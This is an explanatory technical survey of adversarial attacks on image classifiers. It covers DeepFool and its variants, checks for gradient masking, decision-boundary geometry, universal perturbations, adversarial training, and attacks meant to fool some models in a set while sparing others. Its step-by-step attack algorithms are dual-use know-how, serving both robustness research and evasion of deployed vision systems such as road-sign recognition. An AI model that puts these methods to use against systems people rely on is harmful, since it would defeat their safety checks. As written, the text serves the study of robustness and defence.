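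Normalizing the gradient protects an attack when gradient masking distorts the gradient's length, but not when it distorts the direction. If the gradient points away from the nearest part of the decision boundary, the attack may reach a more distant part or fail. Any successful perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one, so masking can make the measured distance to the boundary too large but never too small.

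An early example was defensive distillation, a training method that withstood FGSM and the L-BFGS attack. It made networks so confident that the gradients of the usual loss nearly vanished. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reported that the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated the defense, avoiding the vanishing gradients by using logits.

### How evaluators check for masking

One simple way to check an attack is to remove the limit on perturbation size. An attack that may change the picture completely should always succeed, so a failure points to a problem with the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack failed this check on the robust MNIST network, where it succeeded less than 5% of the time. An attack can also pass the check and still be unreliable, as DeepFool was on the network with obfuscated gradients.

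A stricter limit should never raise an attack's success rate either. In experiments by Shirian and colleagues, APGD fooled a vision transformer on 63.5% of ImageNet images under an L1 budget, but on 67.25% when they also capped the change to each pixel value at 4/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack had missed perturbations within its budget that would have fooled the model.

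Another sign of masking is that an attack without gradients beats the white-box attack. Evaluators often test for this with Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. They can also craft adversarial examples on another model and test whether they transfer to the model being evaluated. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends doing this with high-confidence examples made on an undefended model.

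Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied several of these checks to a defense that compares each image's features with a typical example of every class. The defense builds some of these examples from the labels an ordinary classifier assigns to the current batch of images. Because these labels change abruptly, the defense's scores do too. Wang therefore attacked two smoother substitutes, the ordinary classifier and a version of the defense that used probabilities instead of labels, and tested the resulting images on the real defense. Wang also ran Square Attack directly on the defense.

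The stand-ins were necessary. An earlier version of the defense, which relied only on the current batch, had seemed robust because of masked gradients, but attacks on the ordinary classifier defeated it. The final version still improved robust accuracy, for example from 67.7% to 69.8% on one CIFAR-10 model.

Wang defines the final figure as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. A stricter method counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a separate 30% of the images, the lowest accuracy is 70%, but the classifier labels only 40% of the images correctly under both attacks.

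Scionis and colleagues combine results image by image in this stricter way, but every attack in their pool uses gradients. They acknowledge that their ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defenses that obfuscate gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks. AutoAttack already includes one, so it remains the safer choice for such defenses when used with an attack designed for the particular defense.

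### What DeepFool is still good for

DeepFool is still useful for a quick first estimate of robustness. In the comparison with SuperDeepFool, it needed between 14 and 43 gradient computations per image, while the other established attacks needed at least 100. On AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network, it ran in about a twelfth of DDN's time. It also has few settings to tune, so it is convenient for a first look at a large network or for checking that a test is working.

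If DeepFool finds a very short perturbation, the network is fragile at that image, and no stronger attack can change that. A long perturbation is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a stronger attack may find a shorter one. SuperDeepFool can check for this with little extra computation, but comparing defenses requires an ensemble of attacks.

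## What do minimal perturbations reveal about deep classifiers?

The length of a minimal perturbation is the distance to the decision boundary, and its direction shows which change to the pixels affects the classifier most. Short lengths are the strongest evidence, because an attack can only overstate the distance. Directions are less certain, because an attack can reach the boundary at a point that isn't the nearest one.

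### A close boundary that random noise rarely crosses

In ordinary networks, the decision boundary lies very close to almost every image. On the ordinary WRN-28-10, SuperDeepFool's median perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.09. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, this changes each value by 0.0016, less than half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

A vision transformer did little better. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a ViT-B-16 that classified 98.55% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation on it was 0.10, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for five other attacks. They suggest that transformers and convolutional networks may not differ much in robustness, and that earlier reports of an advantage for transformers came from unfair comparisons. One transformer on one dataset is weak evidence for that, although Shirian and colleagues' L1 attacks in 2026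 also fooled a vision transformer on most ImageNet images.

Random noise affects classifiers quite differently. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into 45 pairs and trained a separate network to tell each pair apart. For every correctly classified image, they computed one gradient and moved the image along it, up to an L2 distance of 5. This attack changed the label of 70% to 99.8% of the test images, depending on the pair. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image for which the attack had succeeded.

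When the noise was as large as the adversarial perturbation, at most 0.26% of the test images in any pair changed label in even one of the 2,000 attempts. The highest figure was 1.5% at twice that size, and it was typically below 5% at five times the size. Most images kept their labels even at ten times the size, although in one example the noise left the airplane hardly recognizable to a person.

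### Why noise misses the boundary

If the boundary near an image is flat, only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. The minimal perturbation lies entirely in that direction, but random noise is spread over all $d$ input dimensions, so only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length does. Random noise therefore has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as the minimal perturbation to cross the boundary. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and almost 400 for a typical ImageNet photograph.

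For example, suppose an image is 0.1 away from the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network, and the random noise added to it has length 1, ten times that distance. The noise typically moves the image only 0.018 toward the boundary or away from it. To cross the boundary, the image would have to move about 5.5 times that far toward it, which happens about once in 70 million attempts.

The few images that did change label in Sutton and colleagues' tests don't contradict this. Their attack followed a single gradient, so it probably overestimated many distances to the boundary. If the true distance was half of what they measured, noise at ten times the measured distance was at 20 times the true one, and would cross a flat boundary in about 5 of 2,000 attempts.

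Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what happens between these extremes. Their attacker must stay within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions but may choose the best perturbation there. For an affine classifier, projecting the gradient onto the subspace keeps only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length, and the distance to the boundary grows accordingly:

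$$\|r_{\text{subspace}}\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r_{\min}\|_2$$

An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, needs a perturbation only ten times the minimal length. This would still be hard to see on many photographs, so noise that is almost entirely random can be dangerous.

The same law holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem requires that a large ball fit against either side of the boundary without crossing it. For $m = d/100$, the ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. The researchers could not check this condition directly in high dimensions, so they instead tested the law on four networks, using a method similar to DeepFool to find both distances. For subspaces from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension, the average ratio was between 1.00 and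 1.10 times the prediction. DeepFool's tendency to overestimate distances matters less here because an error that affects both distances equally cancels out of the ratio.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and found that its bounds also accurately predicted the behavior of deep networks.

Testing with random noise therefore gives almost no information about the distance to the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues added noise to the training images, the networks remained about as vulnerable to attack, and large amounts of noise reduced their accuracy.

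### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The curvature of the boundary at a point $z$ depends on the direction $v$ in which one moves along it. If $g$ is the score gap and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, the curvature is

$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^\top H v}{\|v\|_2^2\,\|\nabla g(z)\|_2}$$

For the circular boundary $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 0.25$, $H$ is twice the identity matrix and the gradient on the circle has length 1. The curvature is therefore 2, which is one divided by the radius of 0.5, compared with zero for a flat boundary.

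DeepFool finds a point on the decision boundary near an image, where the boundary's curvature can then be measured. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) did this in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a LeNet and a Network in Network (NIN) model. At each boundary point, they computed the curvature in a full set of perpendicular directions. The curvature was close to zero in the large majority of directions and noticeable in only a few.

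Those few directions were largely the same from one image to the next. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions for 100 training images and extracted the ones these images shared. The boundary near images outside this set was also much more curved in the shared directions than in random ones.

They then measured how much of various perturbations lay in the subspace spanned by the first 200 shared directions. The table gives the length of the part inside the subspace as a fraction of the perturbation's full length.

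| Perturbation | LeNet | NIN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

For random noise, the fraction of its length in the subspace is about $\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.25$, as expected. For adversarial perturbations it is 0.64, far more than chance would produce. The LeNet also made many more errors when noise was confined to this subspace than when the noise was perpendicular to it. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the network is vulnerable in the shared directions and insensitive to the rest. The claim of insensitivity is too strong, because a fraction of 0.64 corresponds to 41% of the squared length, so more than half of the typical adversarial perturbation's squared length lies outside the subspace.

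The boundary's curvature was also asymmetric, with a negative average near natural images. A minimal perturbation moves the image across that boundary, and the average becomes positive because the sign of the curvature depends on which side it is measured from. Fawzi and colleagues proposed using this change of sign to detect images with very small adversarial perturbations and recover their original labels.

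These measurements assume that DeepFool finds a point close to the nearest part of the boundary. This is reasonable for a LeNet, but on larger networks DeepFool's errors in direction would cause the same procedure to measure curvature in the wrong place. The results for small networks may therefore not hold for larger ones.

A boundary that is nearly flat around each image can still enclose a complicated region. In three tests on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between images with the same label that never left the class. They found one for all 1,000 pairs in each test, including a test with images that had the label only because of an adversarial perturbation. A mixture of two images from a class kept the label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually did not, so the regions, though connected, are not convex.

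*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found similar connections among CIFAR-10 images of ships and argues that linear approximations of the boundary are inadequate. Yet in the same experiments, following the direction given by a linear approximation often produced an accurate estimate of the distance to the boundary. A linear approximation can therefore give a good estimate of the distance from one image even if it fails to describe the whole region.

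### One perturbation for many images

If the boundary has a similar orientation near many images, a single perturbation might fool the classifier on most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such perturbations exist and built them from DeepFool steps:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image $x$. If $x + v$ already has a new label, skip it.
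3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from $x + v$ to find the extra perturbation that changes the label, and add it to $v$.
4. If $v$ is now larger than the permitted size, project it back to that size.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until $v$ fools the network on the desired share of them.

The perturbation was computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested on 50,000 others. With pixel values from 0 to 255, its size was limited to 10 in L-infinity or 2,000 in L2. The average image has an L2 size of about 50,000, so the L2 limit is about 4% of that. The fooling rate is the share of test images whose predicted label changed.

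| Network | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

Random noise with an L2 size of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. A universal perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class for the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The new labels were concentrated in a few classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large parts of the input space. Many of these perturbations also fool other networks.

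Universal perturbations are much larger than the minimal perturbation for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. By the $\sqrt d$ law, the minimal perturbation for a single image is then about 50, so the universal one is about 40 times larger.

A single perturbation can cross many boundaries without being as long if the shortest paths to them point in similar directions. Suppose 10,000 images each lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary. If the shortest paths were all perpendicular to one another, a perturbation that crossed every boundary would need length $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. If they all pointed the same way, length 1 would be enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured where CaffeNet falls between these cases. They scaled each image's minimal perturbation to length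 1, which gives the normal, or perpendicular direction, of the boundary near that image, and put the normals side by side in a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the normals concentrate in a few common directions. The singular values decline slowly for random vectors but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so its normals lie mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input.

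A random vector from the 100 leading directions, again of size 2,000, fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new images. That is almost four times the rate for ordinary noise but less than half the rate for the universal perturbation. Some of the latter difference is because the algorithm searches for the best direction, while the vector here was chosen at random.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) argues that curvature also matters. It first proves that if the decision boundary is locally flat and its normals lie in $m$ dimensions, there is a universal perturbation whose length grows with $\sqrt m$. This perturbation may have to be added to some images and subtracted from others. With a linear two-class classifier, for example, the two classes have to move in opposite directions. In deep networks, however, the normals typically span more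 dimensions than there are classes, so this result allows for much longer perturbations than the algorithm finds.

A perturbation can reach a curved boundary in a direction that would miss a flat one. Consider an image at (0, 0). If the boundary is the flat line $b = 1$, moving the image sideways, along $a$, never reaches it. If the boundary is the parabola $b = 1 - a^2$, moving sideways by 1 in either direction reaches it. A sideways direction in which the boundary bends toward many different images can therefore fool the network on all of them, even though it is perpendicular to every normal.

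Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They found the directions in which the boundary bent most toward 100 training images, then drew random vectors from the subspace of those directions. The vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. They did about as well as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images, and better than random vectors from the subspace of normals.

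The experiment is good evidence that curvature helps universal perturbations, but it doesn't show that curved boundaries are easier to attack in general. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the difficulty of fooling a classifier on one image depends on the distance to the boundary, whatever its shape. The link between curved and vulnerable directions is a correlation found in trained networks.

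Because there are so many shared directions, universal perturbations are also hard to defend against by further training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes through the training set, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the images. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of test images, down from 93.7%. After a second round with new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement.

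### Training on minimal perturbations

Training on perturbations made for each image separately works better, provided they are small. In the original DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on adversarial examples alone, made with either DeepFool or FGSM, the one-step attack. DeepFool's examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on NIN. FGSM's examples sometimes reduced it. The effect on ordinary test error was just as different:

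| Network | Five more epochs on clean images | On DeepFool examples | On FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large for training. A large perturbation can make a handwritten 1 look like a 7, and training the network to call it a 1 then teaches it a mistake. To test this, they doubled and tripled the size of DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and the resulting networks were less robust. FGSM might still be useful for training with a smaller perturbation budget.

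The DeepFool paper also shows how an imprecise attack can mislead. NIN was trained on FGSM examples again, with a lower learning rate, and its robustness was measured after each epoch with both DeepFool and FGSM. Measured with DeepFool, robustness fell after the first epoch and later improved modestly. FGSM missed the initial drop and exaggerated the improvement. DeepFool can mislead too, because its errors on later networks are large and uneven. The experiments also used DeepFool to measure the robustness of networks trained on DeepFool examples, which may have made those networks look more robust than they were.

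Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues repeated the idea with SuperDeepFool, training a WRN-28-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then on SuperDeepFool's examples for another 60, with L2 perturbations of at most 2.6. They compared this network with a published one trained on DDN's examples. The median distance under SuperDeepFool was 1.01 for the new network and 0.73 for the published one, and the new network's median was also at least as large under four other attacks. Its accuracy on clean images was slightly higher, at 90.8% against 89.0%.

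The advantage looks smaller at a fixed budget. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 68.1% for the new network and 67.5% for the older one. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the gap was wider, at 38.1% against 29.6%. The median distance can therefore rise by 38% with almost no gain in robust accuracy at the standard L2 budget, because the median describes images that are farther than 0.5 from the decision boundary.

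Training also made the networks closer to linear. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured input curvature, the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the image changes, and averaged it over images. They also normalized it by dividing it by the length of the gradient.

| Training | Gradient length | Input curvature | Normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.54 | 600 | 74 |
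| On DDN examples | 0.91 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| On SuperDeepFool examples | 0.38 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The fall from 600 to 0.7 exaggerates the change. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten would divide both the gradient and the input curvature by ten without moving the boundary. This rescaling doesn't affect the normalized figure, which still fell by a factor of more than 40.

The reciprocal of the normalized curvature is roughly the distance over which the gradient can change by as much as its own length. For the standard network this distance is about 0.014, much shorter than the typical distance of 0.09 to the boundary, so a linear approximation at the image can be badly wrong at the boundary. For the network trained with SuperDeepFool, it is about 0.6. These are worst-case figures because input curvature measures only the direction in which the gradient changes fastest, so the boundary could still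 be flat in most directions.

Max-pooling made a ResNet-18 slightly more robust and lowered its normalized curvature from 22.8 to 14.9. Such comparisons show that low curvature and robustness tend to occur together, but they don't show which causes the other.

### Competing explanations for the short distances

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on excessive linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up. The success of the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law supports part of this explanation, since it shows that the boundary behaves as if it were nearly flat. But linearity determines only how much longer random noise must be than the minimal perturbation to change the label. It doesn't determine the length of the minimal perturbation itself, because a linear classifier's boundary can be near the data or far from it. The network trained with SuperDeepFool challenges the theory more directly,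 because it is much closer to linear than the standard network, yet its boundary is about 11 times farther away.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) summarizes a different account by Tanay and Griffin, who attribute the short distances to the angle at which the boundary cuts through the data. Suppose each image has two pixels, $(a, b)$, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The boundary $a = 0$ separates the classes at a distance of 1 from each. The tilted boundary $a + 10b = 0$ also labels both correctly, but its distance from each is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. Nothing in the training data discourages the tilt, because the second pixel never varies. On this view, the weakness is a form of overfitting, and better regularization should remove it without hurting accuracy.

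Jetley and colleagues believe that the vulnerable directions are useful to the network. They used DeepFool to move images to the boundary of a chosen class and found the directions in which the boundary was most curved on average. Then they added varying amounts of a single direction to images from the whole dataset. In one NIN model, a faint pattern of diamond-shaped stripes made the network classify a deer as a frog, and it had much the same effect on other images. Another pattern made the network assign frogs to other classes. The network seemed to use the strength of each pattern as evidence for or against the frog class, although the patterns look nothing like frogs to a person.

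The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when the network can no longer use a vulnerable direction. In the tilted example, ignoring the second pixel would not reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues found that classification performance and vulnerability were tightly coupled in the directions they studied, and concluded that a network must lose some accuracy if its response to those directions is suppressed. Fawzi and colleagues found that two natural images differ very little in the shared curved directions. That fits Jetley and colleagues' conclusion if the network relies heavily on faint but informative patterns, but it would also fit a tilted boundary, so it doesn't favor either account.

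In the original DeepFool training experiments, test error fell slightly on all four networks while their boundaries moved away from the data. This is evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since at least some of the vulnerability wasn't contributing to accuracy. However, the networks were small and the gains modest, and Jetley and colleagues' claim is about the loss of entire directions.

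Sutton and colleagues argue that high-dimensional geometry alone can produce vulnerable classifiers. In their simplest model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centers are $2\epsilon$ apart, and the classifier is the flat boundary halfway between them. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the balls overlap almost completely, but in 10,000 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the plane through its center parallel to the boundary. If the points are spread uniformly, their theorems give an error rate below 2 in a million. Practically every point is within 0.15 of the boundary, yet a random perturbation up to that size causes an error less than once in 10,000 attempts. This resistance to random noise depends on the small gap between the classes. When they replaced the balls with two half-balls that touched, random noise often caused errors, and adding dimensions made little difference.

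The model explains how high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to attack can occur together. It doesn't explain why real networks' decision boundaries lie so close to images, because its classes are close together by construction. Training on SuperDeepFool's examples moved the boundary much farther from CIFAR-10 images without changing their 3,072 dimensions, so much of the closeness must come from what the standard network learned.

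## How is DeepFool's step extended to several models?

With one model, DeepFool moves the image to the nearest linearized boundary. To fool several models with one image, an attacker has to cross a boundary of every model, and a step that fools one may undo progress on another. Megyeri and colleagues turn each model's required label into a linear condition on the step, then look for a short step that meets all of them.

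### What the attacker can demand

A target pattern is a list of the labels the attacker wants, one for each model. Most demands accept more than one pattern. Suppose three models correctly label a picture of a handwritten 3:

| Demand | One acceptable pattern | Number of acceptable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All models give the same wrong label | (8, 8, 8) | 9 |
| Each model gives its own chosen label | (8, 5, 2) | 1 |
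| The first model is wrong, the others stay correct | (8, 3, 3) | 9 |
| Every model is wrong in any way | (8, 8, 5) | 729 |

An attacker might want the same wrong label from every model, hoping that the image will also fool models outside the set. As an example of giving each model a different label, *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network* (2018) describes a road sign that a person reads as a right turn, one model classifies as a stop sign and another classifies as a left turn.

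An attacker who wants only one manufacturer's product to fail could use a perturbation that fools some models but spares others. Kwon, Kim and colleagues studied this case in *Friend-safe evasion attack* (2018), although Megyeri and colleagues believed it was new in 2020. Kwon, Kim and colleagues used two classifiers, an enemy's and a friend's, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 their images always fooled the enemy's and never the friend's. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020), Khan, Yi and colleagues used four MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each of 25 images of a 0, and for each of the 15 ways to choose which networks to fool, they found a perturbation that made the chosen networks classify the image as a 9 while the rest still classified it as a 0. They used gradient descent on a loss summed over the networks, not DeepFool's linear conditions.

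An attack on several models may have no solution. For example, no perturbation can fool only one of two identical networks, because they always give the same output. Khan and colleagues point out that posing the problem assumes a solution exists, which is a strong assumption about how differently the models process their inputs.

Even when solutions exist, finding the best one can be hard because there are so many patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a region of the input space, possibly an empty one, so $C$ classes and $m$ models give $C^m$ regions, or $10^{18}$ for six ImageNet classifiers. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* shows that if the models are linear, every region is convex, so the closest point in any one region is easy to compute. Choosing the region is the hard part, and the paper proves that finding an optimal attack is NP-hard when the number of models can grow,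 even if each is linear and has only two classes. For neural networks, the regions aren't convex, so even finding the closest point in a single region requires an approximation.

### One linear constraint per model

Let $z$ be the current image and $p_i$ the label that model $i$ should give. Let $q_i$ be the highest-scoring label other than $p_i$. Model $i$ gives the right answer, from the attacker's point of view, when

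$$h_i(z) = f_{i,p_i}(z) - f_{i,q_i}(z)$$

is positive. Linearizing $h_i$ at $z$, as DeepFool does, and dividing by the length of the gradient gives

$$w_i \cdot r \ge d_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\nabla h_i(z)}{\|\nabla h_i(z)\|_2}, \qquad d_i = -\frac{h_i(z)}{\|\nabla h_i(z)\|_2}$$

The unit vector $w_i$ points toward the target class, and $d_i$ is the estimated distance to it. If the model already predicts the target class, $d_i$ is negative, and its absolute value is the estimated distance the image can move before the model stops predicting that class.

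The shortest step that satisfies the linearized conditions solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \cdot r \ge d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

This is a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints. With one model, the solution is $r = d_1 w_1$, the step of targeted DeepFool. After each step, the attack linearizes the models at the new image and builds a new program.

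Each constraint compares the target only with its strongest rival at $z$, so another class may score higher than both after the step. The attack can correct for this in later steps because it chooses the rival again at every iteration. In the earlier two-pixel example, where targeted DeepFool stalled at (2, 0), such an attack moves on to (1.9, −0.2), then (2, −0.2), and approaches (2, −0.25), the nearest point of class 3's region.

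Like DeepFool, the program is greedy because it minimizes only the next step. Replacing $\|r\|$ with the distance from the original image would make it more like SuperDeepFool, but Megyeri and colleagues did not test such a version. Their pseudocode also does not keep pixels within the permitted range, although limits on pixel values are linear and could be added to the program as constraints.

### Targeted and protected models

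The first algorithm in *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples*, by Megyeri and colleagues, divides the set into targeted models, which must misclassify the image, and protected models, which must still classify it correctly. At each iteration, it computes one step for each group rather than solving the quadratic program, then takes the longer step to deal with the harder problem first.

To compute the step for the targeted models, the algorithm looks for a wrong label that all of them can reach:

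1. For each wrong label and each targeted model that doesn't already give it, estimate the distance with DeepFool's formula.
2. For each label, note the model that is farthest from it.
3. Choose the label whose farthest model is nearest.
4. Return that model's step toward that label.

Suppose an attack targets two models, A and B. The image is 0.4 from A's boundary with label 8 and 0.7 from A's boundary with label 5. For B, these distances are 0.9 and 0.6. The larger distance is 0.9 for label 8 and 0.7 for label 5, so the algorithm moves the image toward A's boundary with label 5. DeepFool on A alone would have moved it toward label 8.

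Each step moves toward a common label, but the loop ends as soon as every targeted model is wrong and every protected model is correct. The targeted models may therefore predict different wrong labels. An attacker who needs the labels to match would have to change the stopping rule.

For the protected models, the only permitted label is the correct one, so their step has length zero until one of them misclassifies the image. Suppose the attacker must move the image by at least 1 along the first pixel to fool model A, and protected model B stays correct as long as $0.6r_1 + 0.8r_2 \le 0.5$. The first step, (1, 0), fools both A and B. The next step changes the total perturbation to (0.94, −0.08), where B is correct again but A is no longer fooled. The perturbation then zigzags toward (1, −0.125). The quadratic program includes B's constraint from the start, so it would have found this solution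 in one step.

In this example, the zigzag gets closer and closer to a solution but never reaches one. Aiming each step a small fixed distance past the boundary would end the zigzag. The published pseudocode has no such margin, but a step can still take the image across a boundary that is curved.

Megyeri and colleagues tested the algorithm on four sets of eight models, with three sets for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The models in a set had the same architecture but different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks were small and convolutional. For each image that all eight models classified correctly, the researchers used the attack to try to fool each model in turn while the other seven still classified the image correctly, and then to fool all eight.

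Within 1,000 iterations, every attack succeeded on three of the four sets of networks. On the fourth, the MNIST networks with 10 hidden units, attacks failed on 0.2% to 3.5% of images, depending on which models were targeted. The algorithm may have missed solutions that existed for these images. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks took far fewer iterations than attacks on the MNIST networks, although the CIFAR-10 networks were larger.

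### Three ways to approximate the program

The second algorithm, from *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, accepts any set $P$ of target patterns:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Stop if the models' labels match a pattern in $P$, or after a set number of iterations.
3. For each pattern in $P$, linearize the models at the current image and find an approximate solution to the quadratic program.
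4. Take the shortest of these solutions.
5. If it is longer than a limit $\eta$, shorten it to length $\eta$.
6. Add it to the image and return to line 2.

Megyeri and colleagues compare three approximations for line 3. All three leave out models that already give the required label. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the directions $w_i$ of the remaining models, let $d$ be the vector of those models' distances, and let $j$ be the model with the largest distance.

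| Method | Step | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | $d_j\, w_j$ | Fix the farthest model |
| AVG | $d_j\, v / \lVert v\rVert_2$, where $v = \sum_i d_i w_i$ | Follow the distance-weighted mean direction |
| PINV | $W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} d$ | Reach every linearized boundary exactly |

PINV refers to the pseudo-inverse, $W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1}$. When the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, multiplying this matrix by $d$ gives the shortest solution of $Wr = d$.

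The formulas printed in the paper contain two mistakes, and Megyeri's doctoral thesis, *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning* (2023), repeats both. The first is a sign error. The printed $w_i$ points from the target class toward its rival, but the MAX, AVG and PINV steps don't reverse it, so they would move the image away from every target. The second is in the pseudo-inverse, printed as $(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$, which requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per pixel value. That matrix has no inverse when there are fewer models than pixel values. The table above corrects both mistakes. The attacks in the experiments succeeded, so the code presumably didn't contain the sign error.

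### The approximations on a small example

Take two affine models with directions $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose both targets are at distance 1. The constraints are

$$r_1 \ge 1, \qquad 0.6r_1 + 0.8r_2 \ge 1$$

Neither model's shortest step satisfies both constraints, because (1, 0) misses B's constraint by 0.4 and (0.6, 0.8) misses A's by 0.4. The shortest perturbation that satisfies both is (1, 0.5), with length 1.118.

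PINV finds it in one step. A and B are tied under MAX, so suppose it starts with A. It moves to (1, 0), then closes B's remaining gap of 0.4 by adding (0.24, 0.32). The resulting perturbation, (1.24, 0.32), has length 1.281. The second step also moves the input an unnecessary 0.24 past A's boundary, which MAX cannot undo.

AVG moves along $w_A + w_B = (1.6, 0.8)$, which is the direction of the best perturbation. Its first step has length 1 and reaches about (0.894, 0.447). Each further step closes about 89% of the remaining gap, so the total perturbation approaches the one PINV finds.

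If the distances are 3 and 1 instead, the ranking changes. The shortest perturbation is now (3, 0), because moving far enough for A takes the image past B's boundary as well. The total lengths are:

| Method | Distances 1 and 1 | Distances 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1.118 | 3 |
| MAX | 1.281 | 3 |
| AVG | approaches 1.118 | 3.070 |
| PINV | 1.118 | 3.162 |

PINV does worst here because it treats the constraints as equalities. Moving 3 toward A's target would put the image 0.8 past B's boundary, so PINV adds a sideways movement to bring it back exactly onto that boundary, giving (3, −1). This correction can become very large if the directions are nearly parallel. With $w_B = (0.96, 0.28)$ and the same distances, PINV's perturbation has length about 7.35, although moving 3 toward A's target is still enough.

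The signs of the weights in PINV's step show whether this problem occurs. The step is a weighted sum of the $w_i$, with weights $(WW^\top)^{-1}d$. If no weight is negative, the step is the exact solution for the models it includes. In the example with distances 3 and 1, B's weight is −1.25, so B's term in the sum pushes B away from its target label.

Megyeri and colleagues' claim that AVG can't overshoot holds for a single step, because that step is only as long as the largest distance and no shorter one could satisfy every linearized constraint. The total can still be too long, as it was at 3.070, because AVG's first step was aimed partly at B, which was unnecessary.

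If the directions are perpendicular, the three methods give the same result, except that AVG leaves a small gap after any finite number of steps. They agree because a step toward one model's decision boundary doesn't change the distance to another's.

### Would an exact solver be better?

Megyeri and colleagues had two reasons for not solving the quadratic program exactly. The attack might have to run a solver many times, which could be slow, and the linearized constraints might have no solution even when the original problem has one.

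The first reason is weak for sets of this size. The exact solution is a weighted sum of the $w_i$ with no negative weights, so the solver needs to find only one number per model, however many pixels the image has. For six models, it could even try all 63 subsets of constraints that might hold as equalities. This takes little computation compared with the forward and backward passes through six deep networks.

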